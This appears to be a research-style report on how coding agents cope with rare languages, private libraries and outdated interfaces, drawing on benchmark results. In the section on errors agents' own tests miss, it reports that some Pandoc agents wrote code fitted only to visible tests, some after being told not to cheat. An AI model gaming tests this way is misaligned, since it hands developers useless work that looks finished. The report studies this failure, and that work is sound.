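GPT-5.5 needs about 30% more tokens in both Java and OCaml than in Python, so its extra token use in OCaml may have little to do with rarity. Wu and colleagues note that The Stack v2, a large public code collection, has around 200 gigabytes each of Java and Python, compared with 12 gigabytes of Rust and even less OCaml. For Qwen and Gemma, however, OCaml is the language that stands out for high token use.

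GPT-5.5 also ran Python code while solving 27% of the OCaml problems, either for a quick calculation or to try out a whole solution before translating it to OCaml. On one hard problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent 23 turns exploring in Python, then wrote an OCaml program that passed all 42 tests on the first attempt. The strongest agents in the Brainfuck experiments relied on Python in a similar way.

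Across the three open models, the finished program typically made up only 4.5% to 8.4% of the output tokens, depending on the language, and the rest went into the work of producing it. OCaml programs were about as long as Java ones, but the models used many more tokens correcting errors in OCaml. This weakens the case for having agents use very concise languages to save money. Programs in J, a terse and rarely used language, averaged only 70 tokens on tiny exercises, but obscure languages of this kind generally cost more in the zstd experiment.

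A few very long runs can dominate a workload's total token use, so the increase on a typical problem can differ from the increase across the whole workload. Counting the tokens from failed runs, GPT-5.5 used 1,998 tokens per solved problem in Python and 2,181 in OCaml, only 9% more. By the same measure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used slightly fewer tokens in OCaml than in Python, while Gemma used 43% more. GPT-5.5 also took longer in OCaml, with a median time of 27 seconds per problem compared with 18 in Python.

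The chess engines, some of which are in the table, show how large the differences can be for bigger programs. The costs are estimates that use the same price per token for both agents, so they can be compared but don't match what the agents' makers would charge. The ratings are in Elo points, measured in games against the same opponents. An engine rated 100 points above another should win roughly two games out of three.

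| Language | Agent | Prompts from the developer | Estimated cost | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java | Claude Code | 3 | $2 | 2096 |
| Rust | Claude Code | 55 | $103 | 1989 |
| Ruby | Claude Code | 46 | $48 | 1753 |
| Java | Codex | 7 | $31 | 1509 |
| Rocq | Claude Code | 4 | $1 | 1499 |
| COBOL | Codex | 24 | $474 | 1365 |
| Brainfuck | Codex | 30 | $235 | 1299 |
| COBOL | Claude Code | 46 | $182 | 1274 |
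| APL | Codex | 26 | $156 | 686 |

According to Acher and Jézéquel, an engine in a mainstream language cost between $2 and $115, with a median of about $40 and seven prompts. A Brainfuck or COBOL engine cost between $60 and $480 and took roughly 25 to 50 prompts, each of which takes up a developer's time. With Claude Code, the Brainfuck engine took weeks to complete.

However, rarity explains only part of this. The cheapest engine in the table is in Rocq, a language for writing machine-checked proofs that few programmers use. The developer had no fixed budget and worked on each engine until its play stopped improving, so a high cost can reflect persistence as well as difficulty. Acher and Jézéquel found that cost tracked the number of testing rounds more closely than it tracked the language. With only one to three sessions per language, luck probably played a part too.

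In a more controlled comparison, Codex translated the strongest Java engine into Rust and COBOL. The COBOL version cost less to produce ($344 compared with $472), but it was rated 1404 and the Rust version 1922. The Rust engine would be expected to score about 95% in games between the two. The COBOL engine is probably weaker mainly because it runs more slowly and so can't search as far ahead in the time allowed. A human translator would face the same problem, and more training in COBOL wouldn't remove it.

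The strongest models Wu and colleagues tested now have almost no disadvantage when writing short programs in OCaml. It is less clear whether the disadvantage has shrunk for large programs in much rarer languages, because the chess and zstd experiments used models older than GPT-6 Astra.

### Errors that the agent's own tests miss

In the zstd experiment, 36 of the 40 Clojure decoders written at medium effort failed hidden tests because of the same mistake. File formats usually number a byte's 256 possible values from 0 to 255, but Clojure runs on the Java virtual machine, where bytes range from −128 to 127. Clojure's `byte` function accepts only numbers in that range, so `(byte 200)` stops the program with an error. The function `unchecked-byte` would convert 200 to −56, which is stored as the same eight bits.

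A decoder that uses `byte` to write out the decompressed data works on plain English text, where every character has a code below 128, but fails on the first accented letter and on almost any image. An agent that tried a file with either would have seen the error at once and could have fixed it by changing one word. But the agents had to invent their own tests, and most evidently didn't try such a file.

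At the highest effort setting, the mistake affected only 5 of the 40 decoders. The model was the same, so its training in Clojure can't explain the improvement. With more effort, the agents either tested more thoroughly or thought more carefully about bytes. This supports the view that a strong agent can make up for gaps in its knowledge while working, if it puts in the effort. Agents writing Clojure also did much better on Pandoc, which mostly handles text.

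Weak agents are particularly likely to miss such errors. In the Brainfuck experiments, Sharma and colleagues saw weaker agents test a program on one example, submit it, and then fail on unusual inputs. Even agents told to test thoroughly sometimes left out the unusual cases.

Agents also miss errors in languages they know well, such as C and C++, which have decades of public code and documentation. A quick check of the Pandoc programs found memory errors in every C version and all but one of the C++ versions. In one C version, an incomplete table in a LaTeX document could cause an out-of-bounds memory read. The Pandoc tests weren't designed to find such errors.

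Visible tests can make this worse. When the Pandoc agents didn't know about the hidden tests, several passed every visible test with code so narrowly fitted to those tests that it was useless for anything else. Some did this even after being told not to cheat. Once the agents knew hidden tests would decide their score, they passed fewer of the visible tests but substantially more of the hidden ones.

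The chess agents made a different mistake. They tested their engines' strength themselves, usually without being asked, and overestimated it. The largest overestimate was for the assembly engine, which had a claimed rating of 2481 and a measured rating of 1403. If rarity were the main cause, the overestimates should be much larger in rare languages. The ratings Acher and Jézéquel report give a median overestimate of 217 points for 13 engines in mainstream languages and 285 for nine in other languages. The difference is small, given that the margins of error on individual ratings range from about 50 to 300 points.

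The inflated ratings were due more to how the agents tested. They typically ran only 10 to 30 games against each opponent and allowed very little time per move. The agents then used these ratings to decide which changes to keep, so the errors affected the rest of the work. The developer stopped work on one C engine after four prompts and $22 because its rating appeared to be as high as 1972, but its real rating was about 1400.

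Better measurement helped a lot in the one case where Acher and Jézéquel tried it. They restarted work on another C engine with the same model but had the agent measure the engine's progress against two opponents of known strength. Its rating rose from 1415 to 1798 for about $30.

None of these experiments compares older and newer models on errors that the agent's own tests miss. Newer models may well make fewer of these errors, but the clearest improvements so far came from more effort and better tests. A company can use both today, in any language, though good tests require someone who knows what the program should do.

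## Whether documentation can stand in for training

Model developers have little reason to train on one company's library, so an agent usually has to learn it from its documentation, source code and test runs. A few pages of grammar raised GPT-5's score in Cangjie tenfold. But a private library can have hundreds of functions, so the agent has to find the right ones and then learn how to use them.

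### Finding the right pages

The numba-cuda library, which runs Python code on graphics processors, has 725 functions. A typical task in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark for the library needs about seven of them. A prompt with all the documentation would be long and mostly irrelevant, so developers often use retrieval, in which software searches the documentation and gives the model only the parts that seem relevant.

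Suppose the task is to rescale each row of a table so that its values run from 0 to 1, and to turn rows of identical values into zeros. A full retrieval process has five steps:

1. A model splits the task into smaller jobs, such as finding each row's smallest and largest values, dividing, and handling the rows where those values are equal.
2. The software looks for functions that might do each job. It converts the job and every function's description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, called embeddings, and picks the functions whose numbers are closest to the job's. A model may then reorder the candidates.
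3. The software puts the descriptions of the best candidates in the prompt.
4. The model writes the program.
5. The software runs the program and returns any errors, and the model corrects them.

*Learning from Execution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at this task that failed even though the model had the right descriptions. The model called `equal`, `where` and `divide` from the ndonnx library but combined results of different shapes, and the program produced invalid values. The mistake appeared only when the program ran.

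Finding the right descriptions is hard too. Zhang and colleagues tested three retrieval systems, which found only 19–23% of the functions that the ndonnx tasks required and 4–10% of those for numba-cuda. Irrelevant results can also hurt performance. When the simplest system added numba-cuda documentation to ordinary Python exercises, the score of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 85.4% to 59.0%. Another small model tried to use the graphics processor to check whether a dictionary's keys were all in upper or lower case.

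A stronger model would probably ignore irrelevant documentation. A coding agent can also search the files itself, and search again if the first results don't help.

### When the model has the right descriptions

Zhang and colleagues compared performance with and without documentation. The prompts with documentation already described the right functions, so the models didn't have to search for them. The researchers also trained three small models on the libraries, and the table gives pass@1 scores for these models.

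| Model and library | No help | Documentation | Training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, ndonnx | 20.4% | 38.1% | 48.2% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, ndonnx | 23.4% | 52.6% | 48.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ndonnx | 15.9% | 30.4% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, numba-cuda | 10.6% | 18.0% | 24.1% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, numba-cuda | 16.0% | 25.0% | 35.6% | 38.2% |
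| Llama 3.1 8B, numba-cuda | 8.1% | 13.1% | 23.6% | 27.8% |

Documentation reduced calls to nonexistent functions from about 26% of the models' ndonnx calls to less than 2%. But the models still used less than half of the functions the tasks required, even though the prompt listed them all.

The training method, PriCoder, has a model write its own exercises. The model receives descriptions of one to five functions and writes a task and a solution that uses them. Later it combines two or three exercises into a harder one. PriCoder discards a solution if it has invalid syntax, if it fails tests that the model wrote for it, or if a model acting as a judge rejects it. The process produced 20,000 exercises for ndonnx and 6,000 for numba-cuda.

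Training alone beat documentation alone in five of the six rows. However, PriCoder makes its exercises from the documentation and needs a working copy of the library to check them, so it can't help a company that has neither. PriCoder's main advantage is that it gives the model thousands of chances to practise what the documentation describes.

These results are a poor guide to stronger models. DeepSeek-V3, which is nearly 100 times larger than the models in the table, solved 27.2% of the ndonnx tasks without documentation and 37.9% with it. Qwen2.5-Coder scored higher with the same documentation, so the scores must depend on more than general ability. Zhang and colleagues did not train any of the larger models.

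### Which kinds of documentation help

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested what a description needs to contain. It counts a function as new to a model if the library added the function or changed its parameters after December 2023, and if the model, without help, fails all three attempts at a task that requires it. The same function can therefore be new to one model and not to another.

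The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and 1,670 tasks, covering 856 functions from 20 Python libraries. A program had to call the function being tested, so equivalent code without that call did not count. The model gave one answer per task and could not run any code.

| Information about the function | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8% |
| Explanation in prose | 3.2% |
| Name | 20.4% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
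| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Name, parameters and examples | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |
| All of the above, found by retrieval | 51.0% |

When the model already had the function's name and parameters, adding the prose explanation raised its score from 43.0% to 46.9%. The explanation scored low on its own because the task descriptions never name the function, and a model that knows only what the function does usually can't guess its name.

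Examples helped most, but the benchmark favours them somewhat because a model had used the same examples to write the tasks. When Liu and colleagues replaced them with fresh ones, the score for examples alone fell from 67.8% to 61.0% on the tasks they could compare, still well above the score for any other single kind of information. For functions whose parameters had changed, however, fresh examples did worse than the name and parameters, perhaps because an example does not always use the parameter that changed.

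Even when retrieval found the right function, the model solved fewer tasks (65.3%) than when it received only that function's documentation (74.7%). The search may return only part of the documentation, along with distracting text about other functions.

Given all the information, the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the same model solved about 84–85% of the tasks. But Liu and colleagues had already removed the tasks that GPT-5-mini could not solve with full documentation, so these scores overstate how well the models would do with documentation on unfiltered tasks.

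### Practice with the same functions and with other functions

Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder 7B in two ways. In the first, they trained it on some functions and tested it on others. Without documentation, the trained model still solved at most 2.3% of the test tasks. With documentation, training raised its score from 71.3% to 82.8%, and to 85.3% when the training prompts included documentation, some of it irrelevant. Training had made the model better at using documentation for functions it had not learned.

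Part of this gain may be specific to the benchmark. Before training, the model ignored the function and wrote its own code in 24 of the 348 test tasks, and afterwards in only one. The benchmark forbids this, but elsewhere such code would not always be wrong, although programmers often want an agent to use the company's library. The trained models also fixed many errors in the code around the function call, which is better evidence of a general skill.

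In the second experiment, the model was trained on two tasks for each function and tested on a third. Without documentation, it solved 19.5% of the test tasks, compared with 1.9% for a model trained on other functions from the same libraries. It solved 97.4% of the training tasks, so it had mostly memorised those programs. With documentation, the two models scored 74.6% and 73.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

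In this test, documentation helped far more than training on the same functions, which seems to contradict the results for PriCoder. The amount of practice probably explains much of the difference. PriCoder used 20,000 exercises for ndonnx, or more than 100 for each of the library's 179 functions, whereas Liu and colleagues used two per function. A few examples of a function can teach a small model some of what it needs, but they are a poor substitute for documentation it can consult when needed.

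### An order of calls that the documentation leaves out

Even accurate documentation can omit something essential. Suppose a company has a private Python library for invoices, with this documentation:

```text
Invoice()                      Creates an empty invoice.
Invoice.add_item(name, price)  Adds an item at the given price.
Invoice.set_currency(code)     Sets the currency. The default is "EUR".
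Invoice.total()                Returns the total as text.
```

An agent has to create an invoice for a book that costs 1,500 yen. It writes:

```python
invoice = Invoice()
invoice.add_item("Book", 1500)
invoice.set_currency("JPY")
print(invoice.total())
```

Every call matches the documentation, which gives no sign that their order matters. But the program prints `150000 JPY`, which is 100 times the correct amount.

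Running the program reveals the mistake only if the agent tests a currency that triggers it. With a price of 15 and the currency `"USD"`, the same program prints `15.00 USD`, which is correct. An agent that tested only in dollars would conclude that its code worked. If it tested in yen, it could try setting the currency first and would get `1500 JPY`, which would show that this order works for yen but not why.

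The source code explains the result:

```python
DECIMALS = {"EUR": 2, "USD": 2, "JPY": 0, "KWD": 3}

class Invoice:
    def __init__(self):
        self.currency = "EUR"
        self.units = 0

    def set_currency(self, code):
        self.currency = code

    def add_item(self, name, price):
        self.units += round(price * 10 ** DECIMALS[self.currency])

    def total(self):
        places = DECIMALS[self.currency]
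        return f"{self.units / 10 ** places:.{places}f} {self.currency}"
```

The library stores prices in the currency's smallest unit. When the agent adds the book, the currency is still the euro, which has two decimal places, so `add_item` multiplies 1,500 by 100. The yen has no decimal places, so `total` doesn't divide by 100. Dollars work because they have two decimal places, like euros. The agent has never tried Kuwaiti dinars, but an item priced at 15 dinars would, from the code, come out as 1.500, a tenth of the right amount.

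Source code has limits too. It shows what the library does but not whether the company intended it. An agent might reasonably treat this behaviour as a bug and change `set_currency`, which could break another program that already corrects for it. If the library only passes requests to an outside service, the agent may be unable to read the code that determines the behaviour.

A usage example that set the currency first would have prevented the mistake without anyone explaining the rule. This may be one reason examples did so well in *NovelAPIBench*.

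### Keeping lessons from earlier runs

An agent that discovers the rule about currencies will lose it when the session ends unless something records it. Li and colleagues built MemCoder, a system that records such discoveries automatically without changing the model.

After each task, MemCoder runs the program against the task's tests. If the program passes, it saves the code under each library function the code used. It also saves the whole solution and examples of how one function's output feeds into another. If the program fails, a model picks out which function, if any, was at fault and writes a short guideline for using it. The next time retrieval selects that function, its guideline and a working example go into the prompt along with the documentation.

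For example, one guideline was to convert raw inputs with `ndonnx.asarray` before comparing them. The documentation wasn't explicit enough about this, and a model without the guideline repeated the mistake of comparing unconverted inputs.

MemCoder raised pass@1 on the same ndonnx and numba-cuda benchmarks by an average of 18.4 percentage points across five models and three retrieval systems. The table shows the ndonnx results for the two largest models with the most elaborate retrieval system.

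| Help available | Qwen3-32B | GLM-4-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 34.9% |
| Retrieved documentation | 32.5% | 33.1% |
| Exactly the right documentation | 51.5% | 56.2% |
| Retrieved documentation and saved lessons | 62.7% | 69.2% |

Lessons from earlier tasks more than made up for the imperfect search. The larger models attempted each task only once, so they weren't benefiting from earlier attempts at the same problem. GLM-4-Plus relied most on lessons about individual functions, while Llama 3.1 8B relied most on complete solutions to similar tasks. The Llama result fits the earlier finding that written advice did little for weaker agents in Brainfuck, while a library of working code helped some of them a lot.

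However, MemCoder was tested under favourable conditions. All the tasks in each benchmark use the same library, and each task comes with about nine tests that people had checked. Most requests at a company don't come with such tests. With weaker tests, MemCoder could save a bad lesson. In the invoice example, a program that adds the item first would pass a test in dollars, and MemCoder would store it as a good example.

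How a system organises its notes also matters. Li and colleagues tested two general methods for saving past experience, and one of them reduced GLM-4-Plus's score on numba-cuda from 54.6% to 17.1%. A company that lets agents keep notes should therefore check whether the notes improve later work.

### What newer agents do with documentation

The models in these private-library studies are much weaker than the best agents of late 2026, and most gave a single answer. There is less evidence about stronger agents that can open files and run code, but it suggests that documentation can close much more of the gap if the agent reads it.

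Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* describes tests on Next.js, the company's framework for building websites. The tasks used functions from version 16 that were not yet in models' training data. In one condition, the agent had the documentation as a skill, a package it could choose to open. In another, AGENTS.md, a project file the agent sees at every step, contained an index of the documentation and an instruction to consult it.

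| Documentation | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Optional skill | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index always in view | 100% |

The agent did not open the optional skill in 56% of cases. The index was only 8 kilobytes and mostly listed where to find each page, so the agent still had to open the pages itself. But the index was always in view, so the agent didn't first have to decide whether it needed help.

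All the pass rates that Vercel reports are consistent with 19 tasks, so the test suite was probably small and the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Vercel also doesn't name the model, and it has an interest in showing that agents work well with its framework. Still, the difference between 53% and 100% is large, and the documentation was available in three of the four conditions.

Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of recent models in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*. They asked strong agents to write 15 kinds of library from scratch, such as one that reads command-line options in Rust. Three cheaper agents, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM 5.3 Flash, then used each library to solve 242 problems in four languages without internet access. For comparison, the cheaper agents also solved the problems with an established library written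 by people, and with no library.

The score for each program combines correctness with simplicity:

score = (share of tests passed)² × simplicity

Simplicity compares the program's length and complexity with those of an expert's solution that uses the established library. A program scores 0.64 if it passes 80% of the tests and is as simple as the expert's. It scores 0.67 if it passes every test but is 1.5 times as long and complex. The table gives averages, with scores and simplicity multiplied by 100.

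| Library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Score | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 48.9 | $0.17 |
| Written by GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 58.7 | 45.1 | $0.16 |
| Written by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | 31.2 | $0.18 |
| Established library | 85.4% | 61.5 | 46.6 | $0.24 |
| None | 86.4% | 46.3 | 34.4 | $0.10 |

No model could have seen the new libraries in training, yet the agents passed about as many tests with them as with the established ones. With Opus 5.5's libraries, the agents also wrote slightly simpler programs at a lower cost. These results are hard to explain if competence with a library depends mainly on how often it appeared in the training data.

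But the test was easier than using a typical private library. The agents could solve every problem without a library, and they passed just as many tests that way. In 11 of the 15 tasks, the designers also reproduced the main ideas of the established library in the new one. A new library that copies the structure of clap, a popular Rust library, would be largely familiar to an agent trained on clap.

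Even these agents often failed to look for what they needed. GPT-5.6 Luna searched the library's files for function names it expected to find, so it missed features it didn't know about. When the prompt only asked it to use the library and write little code, it never opened the library in 24% of its attempts. A more detailed prompt that told it to read the documentation led to simpler programs. More reasoning effort mainly improved correctness. Between the low and high settings, the number of library files it read rose from 2 to 15, and the share of tests it passed from 51.4% to 84.5%.

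Stronger agents made better use of the established libraries. In a separate test with those libraries, Opus 5.5 scored 66.9 even though its prompt gave less guidance, compared with an average of 46.6 for the cheaper agents. Orlanski and colleagues didn't run the same test with the new libraries, so it's unclear how well the strongest agents would use an unfamiliar one.

### What library authors can change

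A library author can sometimes remove the need for documentation. The invoice library could require the currency when an invoice is created, as in `Invoice("JPY")`, so that new invoices could not have items added before the currency is set. If that would break too many existing programs, `set_currency` could stop with an error when the invoice already contains items, instead of letting the program produce a plausible but wrong amount. The error message could include an instruction for the agent to set the currency first.

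Orlanski and colleagues found that awkward library design was a bigger problem than missing features. They examined 810 programs that failed some tests and were longer than the expert's solution. In 64% of them, the main reason for the extra code was that a suitable library feature was too rigid or took too much code to use. A missing feature was the main reason in only 14%. In a smaller sample, 41% of the lines that agents wrote to rebuild features duplicated something that was already in the library but was hidden or broken.

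They also tested whether advice could improve the design by telling GPT-6 Astra to sketch the programs that would use the library before writing it, include runnable examples, and have other agents try it out. Its libraries' average score rose from 44.1 to 46.4, but the cost of designing each one nearly doubled, from $4.51 to $8.24. The guided libraries also shared fewer function and class names with the established ones, so the less familiar names evidently didn't cancel out the gain. Because Astra received all the advice at once, the result doesn't show which part helped.

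Next.js now installs the documentation for each version with the framework itself and adds an instruction to AGENTS.md to read it before writing code. Some of its error messages list several possible fixes, with links to pages that explain the trade-offs and common mistakes. The developers have also retired the skills that taught general knowledge of the framework, and now use skills only for procedures with many steps. These changes are consistent with Vercel's results, but the announcement gives no measurements of their effect.

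Hugging Face's *Is it agentic enough?* (2026) reports that a change can help strong agents but hurt weak ones. The company added a command-line tool to transformers, its popular library for running AI models, and wrote a skill that explained the tool. The tool let an agent classify the sentiment of a sentence with one command instead of a Python script. It was not in any model's training data, but agents with the skill used it in 55.3% of their runs. Large open models such as Kimi-K2.6 finished their tasks faster and in fewer steps.

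The much smaller Qwen3-14B did worse with the skill. Its overall success rate was 67% with only the library installed and 43% with the skill. On the sentiment task, it always succeeded with the library's source code and never with the skill. In 39 of its 56 runs with the skill, it either tried to call the new command as one of the harness's own tools, or decided that it had no way to run a model and gave up. A one-line Python call that it already knew would have worked. Hugging Face recommends testing such changes on models of different sizes, which matters for any company that plans to use cheap models for routine work.

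## Whether remembered interfaces get in the way of current ones

When a popular library's interface changes, a model still remembers the old one from years of public code, with no sign that it is out of date. The documentation has to override that memory as well as describe the new interface, so a changed interface could be harder for a model to use than a completely new one.

The removal of SciPy's histogram function requires only a small edit:

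```python
# Old
import scipy
counts, edges = scipy.histogram(ages, bins=10)

# New
import numpy
counts, edges = numpy.histogram(ages, bins=10)
```

On a current version of SciPy, the old code fails with an error saying that the module has no attribute `histogram`. An agent sees this error the first time it runs the program, and it probably also remembers `numpy.histogram`.

Other changes are harder to notice. PyTorch, a deep-learning library, has deprecated `torch.svd` (marked it for removal) in favour of `torch.linalg.svd`, an example that Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) give in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*. Both functions split a matrix into three parts, but the new one returns the third part already transposed, with its rows and columns swapped. The code that puts a square matrix back together therefore changes too:

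```python
# Old
U, S, V = torch.svd(A)
A_again = U @ torch.diag(S) @ V.T

# New
U, S, Vh = torch.linalg.svd(A)
A_again = U @ torch.diag(S) @ Vh
```

If a model updates the function's name but keeps the `.T` from the remembered interface, the program runs without an error and usually produces the wrong matrix.

### When an update note contradicts memory

Ashik and colleagues tested whether models follow an update when the prompt describes it. They gave 11 models a short note about each of 270 changes to Python libraries and asked them to write a small program using the updated function. For example, they told the models that `scipy.histogram` was gone and `numpy.histogram` should replace it. In a second condition, the prompt also included the function's full documentation.

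A judge model first decided whether each program adopted the change. The researchers then ran the programs that did, using the library version that introduced the change. With the note alone, 74.64% of the programs adopted the change and 42.55% of those ran successfully, or about 32% of all programs. Documentation raised the two rates to 92.87% and 66.36%, or about 62% of all programs.

The table shows the combined result for each kind of change, calculated from the study's counts. In the last column, the models also reasoned before writing code and then checked it against a list of likely mistakes.

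| Kind of change | Note only | Note and documentation | With reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed or deprecated | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Function altered | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| Function added | 33% | 61% | 73% |

Documentation helped least with altered functions, as one would expect if memories of the old versions got in the way. It helped most with removed functions, probably because the models had already learned many of the replacements.

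However, the gap between altered and added functions is weak evidence of a conflict with memory. CodeLlama-13B did unusually badly on altered functions when given the documentation, and excluding that model shrinks the gap from 11 points to 7. The scoring was also harsher for altered functions, because a program could call the function correctly without the new parameter and still count as ignoring the change.

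The types of error also suggest that outdated memories were only part of the problem. After the self-check, 976 of the 2,970 programs still failed, and 195 of these had not adopted the change. Of those 195, 42.1% ignored the update, 16.4% used only the old function and 12.3% mixed old and new. The old function therefore appeared in only about 56 programs, or 6% of the failures.

The other 781 programs adopted the change but didn't run. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of these failures, false assumptions about how the function behaves caused 16%, and 47.9% were unrelated to the update. Some of the wrong parameters may have been remembered from an older version, but others were ordinary slips. For example, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's `cubature` function with a rule named `genz-malek` instead of `genz-malik`.

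Ignoring an update can also be harmless. When asked to demonstrate NumPy's new `unique_values` function, GPT-4o mini called the older `np.unique` and used `unique_values` as a variable name. The program still found the unique values.

With the self-check, about 74% of adopting programs ran, up from about 66%. Most of the gain came from the review rather than the reasoning beforehand. The models did this without running any code, and an agent that ran its code would have caught the `genz-malek` error immediately. The models were old or small. Ten were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters, the other was GPT-4o mini, and all had training cutoffs before December 2023.

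### Choosing between remembered versions

A model usually learns several versions of a library's interface, because its training data mixes code written for many releases. A company that hasn't upgraded a library since 2021 needs code written for the 2021 interface, so a model that always used the newest one would also fail there.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write code for a specified version of a library. Its 328 problems cover 26 Python libraries, and most use versions from 2021 to 2023, which the models had probably seen in training. One problem requires a plot made with version 0.13.0 of the charting library Seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with `bw`, a parameter that this version had deprecated in favour of `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

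The best models of the time solved 48–51% of the problems in one attempt. The table shows how much retrieved documentation helped three of them, and how much a second attempt helped after they saw the error from a failed test.

| Model | One attempt | With documentation | After a failed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

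The error messages helped more than the documentation, though the documentation search found only about half of the relevant pages. Some of the gain from the error messages was limited to the tests the model could see. GPT-4.1's pass rate rose by 28 points on the visible tests but by only 15 on the hidden tests, which determine the scores in the table.

Access to a terminal did not guarantee better results. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a terminal and internet access, solved 48.8% of the problems, the same share as the model solved in a single attempt. But an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search improved from 41.7% to 55.3% when it could also run code with the required library versions installed.

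In these results, problems about newly added features were the hardest, with success rates of 25–50% before the models saw any test errors, and problems about changes in a function's behaviour were the easiest, at 55–65%. However, some of the problems about new features specify a version from before the feature existed, so a correct solution has to work without it. In one of these, Gemini 2.5 Pro called a `log_cdf` method that PyTorch did not have, while the expected solution used SciPy.

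In another problem, the coding assistant Zencoder had to calculate a Bessel function, which is common in physics, using PyTorch 1.10. That version includes the function as `torch.special.i0`. Zencoder searched the web several times, couldn't confirm that the function was available, and wrote its own version. For large inputs, it used the approximation

I₀(x) ≈ eˣ / √(2πx)

A more accurate formula multiplies this by 1 + 1/(8x) and further small corrections. At x = 20, the missing 1/(8x) term is 1/160, or about 0.6%, while the test allowed an error of only about 0.001%. Zencoder treated its knowledge as uncertain and searched the web, so its problem was not misplaced confidence in an old interface. It could have checked the installed library instead, since `hasattr(torch.special, "i0")` would have returned `True` in PyTorch 1.10.

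A more recent benchmark, VersionExec, compares several ways of telling a model which library version it is using. Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, built it from 316 programming tasks and ran each one with older and newer versions of the same libraries. The table gives the pass rates for Kimi-K2.5, the strongest of their three models. The model could not run the code it wrote.

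| Information in the prompt | Older versions | Newer versions |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| Library name and version | 35.3% | 44.3% |
| Retrieved documentation | 35.6% | 40.4% |
| Relevant parts of the installed source code | 37.7% | 46.3% |

Giving Kimi-K2.5 only the library's name and version produced about half or more of the gain that came from giving it the source code. This suggests that the model had already learned some of the differences between versions but lacked information about which version it was using.

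The older versions remained about nine points harder even with the source code. Memories of newer code may explain some of this, but the tasks come from an existing benchmark and may suit the newer versions better. Programs that ran but gave wrong answers were also about as common with the source code (420) as without it (413), and they made up more than half of all failures. Many of these wrong answers probably had nothing to do with library versions.

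Le-Anh and colleagues also describe a mistake that a model avoided when it saw the library's source code. A function in the web library w3lib takes a parameter named `baseurl`, but a model that saw only the project's own code wrote `base_url`. The program stopped with an error, which an agent running the code could probably have fixed on its next attempt.

### Correcting outdated memories

Developers can try to change what a model has learned instead of adding information to the prompt. Lin and colleagues tested ten methods of model editing, which changes a specific piece of learned information without retraining the whole model. For each of three small code models, they collected over 900 examples in which the model consistently completed a program with a deprecated function.

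The most effective method, AdaLoRA, taught the models to use the replacements but also changed their behaviour on unrelated code. Lin and colleagues reduced this side effect by editing only the parts of the model that mattered for the function being updated, leaving unchanged those that mattered for every function. The models had only 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the method would work on the much larger models behind the best coding agents.

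Editing also doesn't solve the problem of choosing between versions. A model that has learned always to write `torch.linalg.svd` will fail in a project that uses a version of PyTorch without that function.

Sometimes a program needs both interfaces. An Android app may run on phones with several versions of the operating system, so developers often keep the old call for older phones:

```java
if (Build.VERSION.SDK_INT >= 23) {
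    hour = picker.getHour();
} else {
    hour = picker.getCurrentHour();
}
```

Models can be good at replacing deprecated calls when explicitly asked. In *A Systematic Study of Deprecated Android API Usage Updates* (2026), Mahmud, Che and Yang report that a model correctly updated deprecated calls in 139 of 156 tasks, and in 147 when the prompt also gave the type of change and how developers usually handle it. These tasks identify the outdated call, so the model doesn't have to notice it.

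### Outdated and vulnerable package versions

Memory also affects which version of a library a model recommends. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from Stack Overflow and asked for Python code with a version number beside each imported library. Each model's median choice was released 9 to 31 months before the model's training cutoff. Qwen3.5-397B had the most recent cutoff, January 2026, but its median choice dated from June 2023.

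The models also tended to choose the same versions. For `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, 75% of the version labels were 2.31.0, although the library has more than 50 published releases. This is probably because older releases have had more time to appear in project files and tutorials. The result fits the exposure view, because the models apparently chose the versions that appeared most often in their training data, even when the data also included newer ones.

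These choices can introduce security problems. In 36.7% to 55.7% of tasks, depending on the model, at least one chosen library version had a publicly known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerabilities were public before the model's training cutoff.

However, the models didn't choose all of those versions. When a model gave no version, Wang and colleagues assumed the latest release as of February 2026. This explains why the most common vulnerable version in the results, appearing 400 times, is Django 6.0.1, even though Django 6.0 came out in December 2025, after the training cutoffs of nine of the ten models. The assumption matters much less for GPT-5.4, which gave a version for 95% of the libraries it used, and 46.2% of its tasks still included a vulnerable version. The study also covered only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a program may never use the vulnerable part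 of a library.

Old versions can also fail to install. Python 3.12 removed the `distutils` module, which many older packages need for installation. When DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the versions, about 91% of its programs for a second set of tasks installed and passed an automatic check for incorrect calls under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12.

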